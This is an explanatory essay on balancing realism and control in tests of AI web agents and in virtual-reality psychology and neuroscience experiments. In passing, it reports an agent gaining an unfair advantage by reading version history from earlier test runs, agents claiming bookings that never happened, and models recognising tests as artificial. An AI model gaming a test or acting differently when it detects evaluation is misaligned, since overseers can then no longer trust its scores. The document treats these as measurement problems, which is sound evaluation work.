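# Realistic simulated environments for testing AI agents: balancing ecological validity and experimental control

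## What ecological validity and experimental control mean

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment service. Before releasing an agent, its developer tries to find out how it will behave, mostly by watching it work in an artificial setting such as a copied website or a mock office with simulated colleagues. The setting often runs in a sandbox, a closed computing environment where the agent can act without affecting anything outside. The results matter only to the extent that they carry over to the agent's real work. A more realistic setting should help with this, but it usually makes the test harder to repeat and interpret. Experimental psychologists have argued over the same problem since the 1940s, and testers of AI agents have borrowed their vocabulary.

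### One shopping test on two sites

*ShopGym* (Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI shopping agent on three real online shops and on copies of them. The copies kept the real product data and imitated the look and layout of the originals, but used mock names and contact details. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, attempted matched versions of the same tasks on the real shops and the copies. Overall, it succeeded in 72.7% of runs on the real shops and 72.4% on the copies, and took about 13 steps on both.

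The results for individual task types differed more than the overall score. The agent found the returns policy in 44.4% of attempts on the real shops and 66.7% on the copies. It also filtered products more successfully on the copies (75.8% against 66.7%), but did slightly worse there on long multi-step errands. Savadikar and colleagues attribute the easier lookups to the copies' cleaner page code and shorter policy pages. A tester who cared mainly about returns and used only the copies would have overestimated the agent, and could not have detected this from the overall score.

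Matched runs also ended differently on the two sites 26.8% of the time, but this overstates the difference between the sites because a model's output also varies from one attempt to the next. If every attempt had an independent 72.5% chance of success, two attempts at one task on the *same* shop would disagree about 40% of the time (2 × 0.725 × 0.275). Tasks differ in difficulty, which lowers that figure, so it is hard to say how much of the 26.8% comes from copying the shop. Repeated pairs of runs on the live shop would show how much disagreement occurs without the copy.

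Testing agents on a copy of a website avoids several problems with live sites. A live shop changes its catalogue, rearranges its pages and shows different visitors different versions. In the experiments for *WebHarbor* (2026), a suite of 153 offline website copies, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one live-web benchmark, and site changes had made 22% of the tasks in another out of date. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier count in which 12% of a sample of web tasks expired within a year. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) points out that changing pages also make it hard to check automatically whether the agent succeeded. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of online merchants, objects that live tests in general don't separate what the agent could not do from what the site did not allow.

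However, the live site has features that the copy lacks, and some of them determine whether a purchase goes through. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 153 everyday tasks on 144 live platforms and blocked only the final request that would have placed the order or submitted the form. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks, far below its scores on established benchmarks. Anti-bot systems stopped many runs, and agents often reached the last confirmation button but did not press it. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so this score is out of date. The tasks in *ClawBench* also involve more form-filling than those in the older benchmarks, so the gap in scores does not isolate the effect of using live sites. When Savadikar and colleagues held the tasks constant, the overall gap almost disappeared.

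### Control and three kinds of validity

Experimental control is the tester's ability to fix, vary and repeat conditions in order to trace a difference in behaviour to its cause. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop whose page displayed eight products, and generated 500 random versions of the page for each product category. In each version they shuffled the products' positions, assigned tags such as "Sponsored" at random, and slightly changed prices, ratings and review counts. Because positions were random, an agent's preference for the top row could not be explained by better products being placed there, as they may well be in a real shop.

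They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which the score *U*<sub>ij</sub> of product *j* on page *i* is the sum of the effects of position, tags, price, ratings and the product itself. The probability of choosing *j* is exp(*U*<sub>ij</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*U*<sub>ik</sub>), where the sum runs over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, the effect of the top row was 1.224, so moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of being chosen over any product that stayed in place by e<sup>1.224</sup>, or about 3.4. The same calculation gives about 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

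*Internal validity* is the degree to which a study supports its own claim about cause and effect. Random placement gives the mock shop study considerable internal validity. *External validity* is the degree to which a finding holds beyond the conditions that produced it, for other subjects, tasks or situations. The study has less of this, though not because of a flaw in its design. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference flipped from the bottom row to the top.

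*Ecological validity* is how closely behaviour in a test matches behaviour in the real setting the test stands for. It is narrower than external validity. The mock shop had no product pages, and the agent made every choice from one screen of eight items. If the position effect recurred across a dozen models and a hundred product categories, that would be evidence of external validity, but the effect could still shrink on a real shop where the agent opens several listings and reads the reviews. Allouah and colleagues accept this and describe their results as a first approximation.

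### Brunswik's cues and the later meaning

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term "ecological validity" with a different meaning, the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, explain this with the example of guessing a stranger's age. The observer cannot see age directly and relies on cues such as hair colour, skin and posture. Grey hair has high ecological validity if grey-haired people really do tend to be older, which does not depend on any experiment. How heavily the observer relies on the cue is a separate correlation, which Brunswik called cue utilisation.

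He complained that laboratories distort these correlations. In the rat experiments of his day, food might always be behind the black door and never behind the white one, so door colour correlated perfectly with food. Few cues outside the laboratory are that reliable. Other designs remove correlations that exist in nature. *Keep it real*, a paper on cognitive neuroscience, reports his further criticism that designs built from a few hand-picked variables often fail even to isolate the variable of interest.

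Both distortions occur in tests of agents. A mock office in which every email from an unknown sender is an attack has the black-door problem: an agent can score perfectly by ignoring strangers, which would make it useless to a sales team. The shop built by Allouah and colleagues has the opposite problem. It assigns tags at random, which removes any link that exists in a real shop between an "Overall Pick" label and a good product. Their estimate of the label's effect on agents' choices is still valid, but predicting how often the label will lead an agent to a bad purchase also requires knowing how often real shops put it on bad products.

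Brunswik's remedy was *representative design*. The researcher first defines the set of situations to which the result should apply, then samples from that set, much as a pollster samples voters. Hammond (1998), a former student of Brunswik's, recalls in *Representative Design* the "double standard" that Brunswik saw in psychology. Researchers would recruit hundreds of subjects to judge other people's characters, show them all the same one or two people, and draw conclusions about how well humans judge each other. The equivalent for agents is to run thousands of attempts on three websites, which measures performance on those sites precisely but doesn't sample the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues came closer to Brunswik's method when they asked participants which websites they regularly used and what they did there. They then had to discard tasks that required a phone code, an identity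 check or a payment they could not safely intercept, so their sample underrepresents those transactions.

Hammond reports two objections. The first is practical, that it is unclear how to sample situations. He answered that a theory must first say which features of a situation matter, and that recordings and computer displays were making such sampling easier. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* applies the idea to apps that advise people whether to see a doctor. It draws test cases from the situations in which people would use the app, so that age and risk of disease stay correlated as they are among real patients. The second objection is that many experimenters don't want to generalise, only to test a hypothesis under conditions they choose. Hammond considered this an impasse. The experimenters' position seems fair for some tests of agents too,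 since someone who asks whether an agent can *ever* be talked into revealing a password needs only one success. But it does not justify a tester who then predicts how often that will happen to customers. Holleman, Dhami and colleagues (2024), in *Representative design*, still defend Brunswik's approach as the direct route to results that generalise.

According to Hammond, someone in the 1970s began to use "ecological validity" loosely, to mean that a result would hold outside the laboratory, and the usage stuck. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, found that psychologists applied the term to stimuli, tasks, settings, methods, data and even theories, seldom defined it, and often used it to dismiss someone else's experiment. Psychologists were having this dispute before the term existed. In the 1890s Wesley Mills objected that Edward Thorndike's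 cats could not act naturally when shut in puzzle boxes, and Thorndike replied that Mills had named no specific fault in the boxes and had "simply" called them unnatural. Holleman and colleagues side with Thorndike. They argue that there is no such setting as "the real world", and that a researcher who studies how people look at each other while baking a cake together should claim to have learned only about cake-baking until there is evidence that the findings apply more widely.

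The criticism applies fully to an agent benchmark that advertises itself as realistic. The term regains most of its practical value once the tester specifies details such as which shops the benchmark represents and whether the customer is logged in with a saved card or is a stranger. Neuropsychologists who assess patients distinguish *verisimilitude*, which means that the test resembles the demands of daily life, from *veridicality*, which means that test scores predict something about daily life. A website copy can look perfect and predict badly, as the returns-policy lookups suggest. Resemblance is a reason to expect behaviour to match, but only a comparison with the real setting can confirm that it does. Another old definition, from the developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, requires that the environment *as the subject experiences it* have the properties the investigator supposes.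 That condition fails if an agent recognises the shop as a test, an ability that testers call evaluation awareness.

### Whether realism costs control

Parsons (2015), in *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control*, describes an "essential tension" between researchers who want ecological validity and those who want control. He traces the modern dispute to a 1978 address by Ulric Neisser, who held that experiments in cognitive psychology had few counterparts in everyday life. Mahzarin Banaji and Robert Crowder replied that the everyday approach lacked the control that scientific progress needs. One of Parsons's examples, the Multiple Errands Test, is much like a web-agent benchmark. Patients with brain injuries run real errands in a hospital or a neighbourhood, buying particular items and writing down information while following a set of arbitrary rules. The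 test predicts everyday difficulties better than traditional tests do, but it is slow and costly, requires the consent of local businesses, and is hard to standardise across locations.

Peeters (2019), in *Virtual reality*, treats experimental control and ecological validity as independent dimensions rather than opposite ends of a single scale, so a study can be high on both or low on both. He argues that virtual reality experiments can be high on both. He concedes that ecological validity is harder to measure. Researchers can check control directly, but they often have to assume ecological validity, because if they could run the study in the real setting, they would hardly need the laboratory. His working substitute is to list the features most central to the real activity and check that the experiment contains them.

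Parsons and Peeters disagree less than their wording suggests, because Parsons also recommends virtual reality as a way to ease the tension between ecological validity and control. Peeters seems right about the concepts, since nothing in their definitions makes one fall when the other rises, and giving up control does not by itself make a test realistic. For example, an agent that visits a live shop through a freshly installed browser, with no cookies or order history, may trip a bot detector that the customer's own browser would have passed. That test is hard to repeat and also unlike the use it is meant to represent. Parsons still has a point about practice, though better technology weakens it. Savadikar and colleagues could generate a synthetic shop for about $60, so getting a good deal of both is becoming cheap. But a simulation contains only the variation that somebody recorded or thought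 to include, and live sites are realistic partly because they do things nobody on the testing team expected.

A tester who follows Parsons will decide what to give up for each piece of realism. Zhang and colleagues reason this way when they say that they trade exact repeatability for ecological validity, and keep full recordings of each run as partial compensation. A tester who follows Peeters will report ecological validity and control separately, with evidence for each, and look for ways to add realism without losing control, such as longer policy pages in the copied shop. A tester can reasonably combine the two views by running a large controlled test to find causes and a small live one to learn whether the controlled test left out something important.

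### The parts of an agent test

Savadikar and colleagues write a task as *T* = (*E*, *s*<sub>0</sub>, *p*, *V*). *E* is the environment, here the shop, and *s*<sub>0</sub> is its starting state. The instruction *p* is written in ordinary language, and *V* is a function that takes the record of what the agent did and returns success or failure. The *environment state* is everything the agent's actions can read or change, such as the catalogue, the basket and the order database.

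The formula leaves out the agent, which has several parts. The *model* is the trained network. On its own it only produces output, so it acts through *tools*, which are functions it can call, such as one that adds an item to the basket. The *system prompt* holds the developer's standing instructions. The *harness*, or scaffold, is the surrounding program that passes inputs to the model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats an agent's score as a joint result of model and harness. Zhang and colleagues likewise caution that their scores might differ with another harness, even on the same tasks.

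The *grader* is whatever computes *V*: a script, another model or a person. It can examine the transcript, which is the full record of the attempt, or the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. These can conflict, as when an agent writes that it has booked a flight but the database holds no reservation. A tester can check the database in a sandbox but not on someone else's live site, so Zhang and colleagues had a model judge the recordings and the blocked final request against a human's attempt at the same task. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers 93% of the time for one agent and 85% for another. Grader errors can outweigh other influences on a score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, where the grader had, among other things, rejected "96.12" because the listed answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and switched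 to a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%.

A *run*, which Anthropic calls a trial, is one attempt at one task. Each run should begin from the same clean state so that earlier runs don't affect later ones. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts. Results vary even from a clean start, so testers repeat each task and must choose which success rate to report. An agent that succeeds in 75% of single runs will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). The second number is more useful for a shop whose customers expect every order to go through.

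## How virtual and augmented reality are used in experiments

Psychologists can reset a virtual street or hospital ward to the same state before each run, as testers do with a sandbox, but they cannot do this with a real one. Virtual reality surrounds a person with a computer-generated scene that responds to their movements, usually through a headset with a small display for each eye. The experimenter decides what the scene contains, while the participant turns, reaches, walks and speaks much as usual. Parsons and Peeters both recommended the technology as a way to gain realism without giving up control.

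### From a head movement to a new picture

A virtual reality system repeats a cycle of tracking, rendering and display, as Bailenson, DeVeaux and colleagues (2025) explain in *Five canonical findings from 30 years of psychological experimentation in virtual reality*. Sensors first measure the head's position and direction. Most current headsets use built-in cameras that film the room, along with motion sensors like those in a phone. The better systems track three dimensions of position and three of rotation, so they register a step to the side as well as a turn of the head. The computer then draws what each eye would see from that position, and the displays show these two slightly different pictures, which the brain combines into a scene with depth. A developers' guide cited in *Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues* recommends less than 20 milliseconds between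 a head movement and the new picture, because longer delays cause discomfort and weaken the illusion.

The measurements used to update the picture also serve as data. In *Remote virtual reality as a tool for increasing external validity*, the psychologist Dejan Draschkow points out that the researcher has the participant's entire field of view, their position, and the movements of their eyes, hands and head, recorded many times a second. In a real café, a researcher would have to reconstruct most of this from video. Such detailed recordings create a privacy problem, because removing the names from a movement log does not make it anonymous. Bailenson and colleagues describe a study in which five minutes of each person's head and hand movements were enough to identify individuals among more than 50,000 users with over 90% accuracy.

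Because the scene is a program, the experimenter can change one feature and leave the rest alone. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident* describes an experiment in which participants watched a virtual string quartet. In one version the musicians occasionally looked at the participant, and in another they never did. Participants found the performance more convincing when the musicians looked at them. The comparison would not have been clean with human musicians, because a player who glances up also changes posture, expression and perhaps timing. The experimenter can also change things that are fixed outside a computer. Martarelli, Chiquet and Ertl (2023), in *Keeping track of reality*, give the example of a world with twice the normal gravity.

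The equipment itself can affect how participants behave. Martarelli and colleagues cite an estimate that 60–95% of participants experience some cybersickness, a form of motion sickness that typically begins 10 to 15 minutes after they put on the headset. Participants who feel sick may hurry, sit still or drop out for reasons unrelated to the simulated situation.

### Immersion and presence

*Immersion* refers to the technical properties of the system, such as its field of view, tracking and delay. *Presence* is the participant's sense of being in the virtual place and of its events really happening. Slater, Banakou and colleagues (2022), in *A Separate Reality*, compare the two to light and colour. A physicist can measure the wavelengths that reach the eye, but the colour a person sees also depends on the person, and different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical. Similarly, one headset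 can produce strong presence in one participant and little in another. Immersion is also hard to rank on a single scale. Martarelli and colleagues see no good way to decide whether a sharp picture on a flat screen is more or less immersive than a blurry one with depth. Some authors also use "immersion" for the psychological reaction.

*Place illusion and plausibility can lead to realistic behaviour* (Slater, 2009) divides presence into two illusions. *Place illusion* is the feeling of being in the place the system depicts, and *plausibility* is the feeling that what seems to be happening there is really happening. Participants have these feelings even though they know that the place and events are not real. Slater argues that people respond realistically when a system produces both.

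Place illusion depends on whether people can perceive the scene by using their bodies as they would in a real room. When they bend down to look under a table or lean sideways to see behind a pillar, the view changes to match. The illusion breaks if they lean towards an object and see individual pixels. Participants can experience the illusion without being interested or successful. *A Separate Reality* gives the example of a cash machine with a confusing menu. If people fail to withdraw money from the real machine, they should also fail with the virtual copy, and this failure does not indicate weak presence.

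Plausibility is more fragile. The scene has to respond to the participant's actions, and some events should be directed at the participant unprompted, such as a stranger smiling at them. If the participant knows the situation well, the scene also has to meet their expectations. Doctors who saw virtual patients complained that they could not read the computer on the virtual desk. In a study of violence between football supporters, some participants objected that supporters would never drink in a bar with that decor. *Inducing and measuring identity levels in professional rugby players* reports the same effect of expertise. Professional players rated a virtual try about 19 points less plausible than aspiring professionals did, on a scale where typical ratings were around 70. Yet participants in a treatment for fear of heights looked down into an atrium, saw a whale swimming between the buildings,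 and accepted it without comment.

These cases suggest that plausibility depends less on overall realism than on the details a particular participant uses to judge that kind of situation. The same may be true of tests for AI agents. A mock office could have many crude parts that don't matter and one wrong detail that reveals it is simulated. A model that has read millions of business documents may be more like the doctor than the visitor who ignored the whale. This comparison assumes only that a model's behaviour changes when it meets something that does not fit, not that the model feels present anywhere.

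Participants can also perceive things that nobody put in the scene. Slater's group recreated a 1983 Dire Straits concert with a simulated audience around the participant. In a pilot study, about half of the 20 participants reported disturbing events, such as men in the crowd staring at them, although the programmers had not included any staring. Some women found the experience frightening. An experimenter who controls everything in the scene still does not control how participants interpret it. The researchers learned about the staring only because they had asked participants to write a short essay about the concert instead of ticking boxes.

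According to *A Separate Reality*, a survey of more than 1,200 papers on measuring presence found that 86% used subjective measures, such as questionnaires, and 12% combined them with objective ones. Questionnaires can create the feeling they are meant to measure. To show this, Slater asked people how "colourful" the previous day had been, a notion he had made up. Their answers correlated with their other answers, just as ratings of presence do. Heart rate is harder to influence this way and rises when people stand at the edge of a virtual precipice, but it is useful only in scenes that should be exciting or frightening.

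Slater's group therefore borrowed a method from colour research that doesn't use rating scales. Participants first experienced the best version of a scene and paid attention either to their sense of place or to the scene's plausibility. They then started from a poor version and improved one feature at a time (the lighting, the field of view, the type of display or their own virtual body) until the feeling matched the original. Participants matching their sense of place chose different improvements from those matching plausibility, which supports treating the two as separate.

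### Which technical features raise presence

Cummings and Bailenson (2016), in *How immersive is enough?*, combined 115 effect sizes from 83 studies and found that more immersive technology has a medium-sized effect on presence. A medium effect is conventionally a correlation of about 0.3, which would mean that immersion accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in how present people feel. Fuller user tracking, stereoscopic images and a wider field of view had significantly larger effects than most other features, including picture and sound quality. This fits Slater's account of place illusion, since tracking and a wide view, unlike finer textures, let people explore by moving.

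Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. In *Presence in video games*, another meta-analysis, the largest gains in presence came from using a headset and motion controller instead of a monitor and ordinary controller. *Non-hierarchical Influence of Visual Form, Touch, and Position Cues* describes work in which shadows and reflections that responded to events increased presence more than lighting quality did. *A Meta-Analysis on the Relationship between Self-Reported Presence and Anxiety* examined virtual treatments for anxiety disorders. Presence and anxiety were more closely related in systems that tracked all six coordinates of head position and rotation than in systems that tracked only three. Stereoscopic depth made almost no difference (the correlation was 0.29 with it and 0.28 without). These correlations are only indirect evidence, because they do not measure how much presence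 each system produced.

A recent experiment gives the picture a larger role. Belga, McMahan and LaViola (2026), in *Effects of Virtual Reality System Fidelity on Presence*, asked 50 people to chase a butterfly with a net through a virtual suburb. Each person tried all eight combinations of three features:

| Feature | Mean presence, low version | Mean presence, high version | Effect size (Cohen's *f*) |
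|---|---|---|---|
| Movement: pointing to jump, or real walking | 4.64 | 5.16 | 1.13 |
| Display: cartoon-like and silent, or detailed with background sound | 4.65 | 5.18 | 1.20 |
| Butterfly: sometimes teleports, or always flies | 4.86 | 4.97 | 0.31 |

Cohen's *f* compares the size of a difference with the variation left unexplained, and values above 0.4 count as large. The first two values are far above that, though the ratings differed by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. Every participant tried every version, so the calculation excludes stable differences between people, which makes *f* larger.

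The result does not overturn the meta-analysis, because all eight versions ran on the same headset with the same head tracking, stereoscopic depth and field of view. The experiment compared two ways of moving around and did not test tracking quality. The better display also added sound to a silent scene, so the ratings cannot separate the effect of the picture from that of the sound. On the evidence so far, picture quality matters less than tracking and field of view. Once a headset does those well, as ordinary consumer models now do, improving the picture and sound together can add as much presence as letting people walk. However, *Presence and Cybersickness in Virtual Reality Are Negatively Related* notes that a wider field of view tends to increase cybersickness along with presence.

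### Milgram's obedience experiment with a virtual victim

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers they were helping with a study of punishment and learning. An experimenter instructed them to give another person, the Learner, a stronger electric shock after each wrong answer. The Learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know this. In one version, 65% of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts despite the Learner's screams. The deception and the distress it caused provoked so much criticism that researchers can no longer run the experiment in its original form.

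In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) repeated Milgram's study with a computer-generated woman as the Learner. All 34 participants knew that she was not real. They sat in a small room with images projected on three walls and the floor, wearing 3D glasses and a head tracker, with a shock machine on the desk and a human experimenter beside them. For 23 participants, the Learner was visible and audible. She grew more and more distressed, said that she had never agreed to this, and demanded to stop. The other 11 saw her only during the introductions, then received her answers as text, without any protests.

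The most persuasive result is that participants who could see the Learner hesitated longer when she stopped answering near the end, which the rules counted as a mistake. They waited a median of 23 seconds before saying "Incorrect", compared with 7 seconds in the text group, and eight of them read the question out again, which nobody in the text group did. Waiting made sense only if she might still reply. Average heart rate among those who saw her rose from 70 beats a minute at rest to 78 in the last part of the session. In the text group, it rose at the start and then fell almost to its resting level.

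Six of the 23 participants who saw the Learner stopped before the last shock, and none of the other 11 did. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because all six would fall in the larger group about 7.5% of the time even if stopping had nothing to do with seeing her. The difference was clearer when Slater and colleagues asked participants whether they had *wanted* to stop, with 12 of the 23 saying yes compared with 1 of the 11. Five of those 12 said they knew Milgram's study well, which may have influenced them, although this knowledge had no significant effect in the statistical analysis.

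The two conditions also differed in several ways at once, because one group saw the Learner, heard her and witnessed her protests, while the other did none of these. Slater and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether a voice alone, or protests in text, would have been enough. In a simulation, a researcher can easily test the voice alone by switching off the picture and keeping the same recording. In a pilot with three participants, they tried a visible Learner who never protested, and one participant still thought he saw signs of discomfort.

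The researchers needed virtual reality to confront people with a suffering victim without deceiving them. A written description would have been just as honest, but people would not have treated it as someone who could answer them. The study did not measure, or aim to measure, how many people would obey in reality. The virtual Learner protested less violently than Milgram's actor, and the participants' reactions were milder. The researchers also note that if virtual reality became indistinguishable from reality, the original ethical problem would return.

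In *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues (2018) reused a version of the simulation with 40 participants and 20 controls to examine Milgram's explanation that people under authority stop attending to their victim.

The 2006 study raises the possibility that an AI agent will behave in a revealing way even if it knows a test is artificial. But the human participants seem to have reacted to faces and voices out of habits they could not suppress, and there is no reason to assume that a language model has similar habits.

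### The trolley dilemma as an action

In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people who read the story approve of diverting it, but that doesn't show whether they would do it themselves, and researchers can't stage the real event to find out. In *Virtual morality*, Navarrete, McDonald and colleagues (2012) placed people in a three-dimensional simulation of the dilemma and let them act.

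Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), who review this experiment and its successors in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, report that it had 293 participants. Some had to act to save the five, and 90% of them sacrificed the one person. The others could save the five by doing nothing, and 88% of them did so. If the groups were about equal in size, a gap this small could easily be due to chance, so the need to act made little or no difference to the choice. It did raise participants' physiological arousal, and people with higher arousal were less likely to sacrifice the one. A questionnaire could have recorded the choices, but measuring people's physical reactions as they chose and watched what followed required a simulation.

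Later experiments compared virtual reality with written versions. In one with 40 participants, 95% sacrificed the one person in virtual reality and 76% did on paper. The gap is often larger in the footbridge version, where the only way to save the five is to push a large man into the trolley's path. In one pair of studies, 70% and 63% pushed him in virtual reality, but only 20% and 10% endorsed pushing in a survey. Other teams found much smaller gaps, such as 43% against 31%. The role of emotion is also unsettled. Higher arousal was linked to more sacrifice in the study with 40 participants, but Navarrete and colleagues found the opposite.

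A choice in virtual reality may differ from a real one even though the participant acts it out. Pushing a computer-generated man harms no one, and participants may push partly because they know that. The experiments show that the format changes the answer, but without a real trolley for comparison, they cannot show which format is closer to real life. They support stronger conclusions when they vary a feature within virtual reality. *Forced-choice decision-making in modified trolley dilemma situations* repeated the dilemma with the same participants while changing details of the scene and tracking their eyes, which would be impossible with an event that can happen to someone only once.

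### Recording from the brains of mice in virtual mazes

Neuroscientists use virtual reality with animals because it lets an animal navigate while its head stays still. The hippocampus, a region deep in the brain, contains *place cells*, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular location. Measuring the voltage inside one of these cells requires an extremely fine glass pipette, and the jolts of running easily dislodge it.

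In *Intracellular dynamics of hippocampal place cells during virtual navigation* (2009), Christopher Harvey, David Tank and colleagues held mice by the head on top of a ball that could turn freely. When a mouse ran, the ball rotated, and a computer moved the scene in front of the mouse to match. The mice's place cells fired at particular points along a virtual track, even though the animals had not gone anywhere. Recordings from inside the cells showed that the voltage climbed gradually as the mouse approached the cell's preferred place, and that its rhythmic fluctuations grew stronger. The electrodes usually used in freely moving animals sit outside the cell and detect its firing but not this build-up.

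Harvey, Coen and Tank (2012) used a virtual maze in *Choice-specific sequences in parietal cortex during a virtual-navigation decision task*. Each mouse saw a cue showing which way to turn and had to remember the cue until it reached a junction. As the mouse ran, a microscope recorded the activity of many neurons in its parietal cortex, a region involved in decisions and movement. The mouse could not have carried this microscope through a physical maze. The neurons became active one after another over the whole length of a run, in one sequence before left turns and another before right turns.

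The method also lets researchers separate things that always go together in nature. For instance, they can make the track pass twice as fast for the same number of steps to find out whether a cell responds to what the mouse sees or to how far it has run. But holding the head still, which makes the recordings possible, also removes the normal balance and acceleration signals that the brain would receive in a real maze.

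### Augmented reality

Augmented reality adds virtual objects to a person's real surroundings instead of replacing them. Some headsets display the objects on transparent lenses. Others cover the eyes and show live video from outward-facing cameras, known as passthrough video, with the virtual objects drawn in. With both types, participants can see their own hands and the real furniture, so the experimenter does not have to supply a virtual body or imitate the feel of a chair. The experimenter also does not have to create an illusion of place, because the participant really is in the room. However, the system must make the virtual objects seem to be in the room too. The tracking must therefore also keep them aligned with the real surroundings, so that a virtual cup does not slide across a real table when the participant turns their head.

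*Social interaction in augmented reality* (Mark Roman Miller, Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which participants met a virtual person who appeared to sit on a real chair. They then had to choose between that chair and an empty one. Nobody wearing the headset sat on the virtual person's chair. Another group took off the headset before choosing and could see that both chairs were empty, but most of them still avoided the chair where the virtual person had been. The experiment depends on augmented reality because in an ordinary virtual room, the chair would have disappeared with its occupant when participants took off the headset. A human actor would have had to get up and leave, so participants would have known that the seat was free.

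Researchers lose some control when they use augmented reality. The light in the room, noise from the corridor and anyone who walks past become part of the experiment, and the researchers cannot reset them. Zhang and colleagues accepted a similar loss of control when they tested web agents on live sites.

### Advice for designing experiments

Bailenson and colleagues recommend virtual reality mainly for experiences that would be dangerous, impossible, counterproductive or expensive to arrange in reality. They also warn against assuming that more presence is better. In some studies, immersive lessons produced more presence but less learning than simpler ones, apparently because they overloaded people's attention. A study of how people read a table of numbers probably doesn't need presence, whereas the Milgram study did because it was about reactions to another person's distress.

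Much of their advice concerns choices researchers make without noticing. They suggest spending at least a few dozen hours in a headset before running a study, and deciding on each setting instead of accepting the default. Sound that comes from the right direction increases presence but can make speech harder to follow, and a wider view may mean the computer has to draw everything in less detail. The participant's virtual body can also affect the result. In one well-known experiment, people with taller avatars negotiated more confidently, and a meta-analysis found an average effect of avatars on behaviour of 0.22 to 0.26. This effect is small, but large enough to distort a study about something else.

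They also want researchers to measure behaviour as well as opinions, and to test people more than once. Virtual reality is still new to many participants, and in studies that follow people over time, time often explains as much of the variation in results as the experimental treatment does. Results from a single first session may therefore partly reflect the novelty of the technology.

Draschkow advises researchers to vary the settings as well as the people, which is close to Brunswik's representative design. He cites a treatment for patients with psychosis who were afraid to go out, which placed them in a virtual café, shop, doctor's surgery and bus. He also proposes sending studies to people who own headsets, which would give larger samples and make repeated sessions easier, though the researcher would have less control over the equipment and the room. Martarelli and colleagues suggest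 running the same experiment on a flat screen and in a headset. If the results agree, the cheaper version may be enough. If they differ, the format matters, but the researcher needs evidence from outside the laboratory to tell which version is closer to ordinary life.

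## Where behaviour in virtual environments differs from behaviour in the real world

The most direct way to test how well a virtual environment substitutes for a real one is to run the same task in both. Neuroscientists have done this in unusual detail with rats and mice, sometimes recording the same brain cells in each setting. Comparisons using human participants are less complete, and they are much harder to make when the real version of the task would hurt someone.

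### Place cells in real and virtual rooms

In *Multisensory Control of Hippocampal Spatiotemporal Selectivity*, Ravassard, Kees and colleagues (2013) tested whether place cells work much the same in a virtual environment as in a real maze. Neuroscientists had tended to assume so after the first recordings of these cells in mice running on a ball. Six rats ran back and forth along a 2.2-metre track in a room with different landmarks on each wall, and along a virtual copy with nearly the same view. In the virtual version, a harness held the rat's body still while its legs ran and the scene moved.

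On the real track, 45.5% of the recorded cells were active, compared with 20.4% on the virtual one. The cells that were active on the virtual track still fired in particular stretches of it, but these were about 26% wider (56 centimetres against 44). Cells that fired in both running directions tended to fire at the same position each way on the real track, but after the same distance run on the virtual one. For example, if a cell fired 50 centimetres from the left-hand end as the rat ran right, on the real track it would tend to fire at the same spot on the way back, 170 centimetres into the return run. On the virtual track, it would tend to fire 50 centimetres into the return run, near the opposite end.

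On the virtual track, the rat's vestibular system (the balance organs of the inner ear) registered almost no acceleration or turning, and there were no smells or textures to tell one part of the track from another. Ravassard and colleagues think that the loss of these cues together silenced many of the cells, but they attribute the switch from position to distance mainly to the missing smells and textures. They reason that balance signals are the same on the outward and return runs, so having them should encourage a distance code, not a position code. Without smells and textures, the rat's own steps and the passing scenery, which are also the same in both directions, drive the cells instead.

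The same laboratory then let four rats search for food in any direction on a round platform two metres across. Aghajan, Acharya and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired spatial selectivity and intact phase precession in two-dimensional virtual reality*, measured how much a cell's firing reveals about where the animal is. The average fell from 1.35 bits on the real platform to 0.33 on the virtual one, and most cells no longer had a clear preferred place. The figure rose to 1.11 bits when visible pillars marked the rewards at fixed spots, so that the rats repeated the same routes, but was 0.39 when the pillars were in random spots. The harness limited balance signals equally in both pillar tasks, so this limitation can't explain the loss on its own.

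Aghajan and colleagues propose that place cells need cues that repeatedly occur together. In a real room, the view from a given spot always comes with the same smells and the same floor underfoot. On a repeated virtual route, the view always comes with the same number of steps, but during free search in virtual reality, no other cue consistently accompanies it. The recovery may look more complete than it was, because the 1.11 bits were measured on repeated routes and the real-world figure during free search.

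This is close to Brunswik's concern with the correlations between cues. Each virtual landmark was accurate, but the cues that normally accompany it no longer did, and this caused the problem. A mock office for an AI agent could fail in a similar way if its emails, calendar entries and files all looked authentic but were inconsistent with one another.

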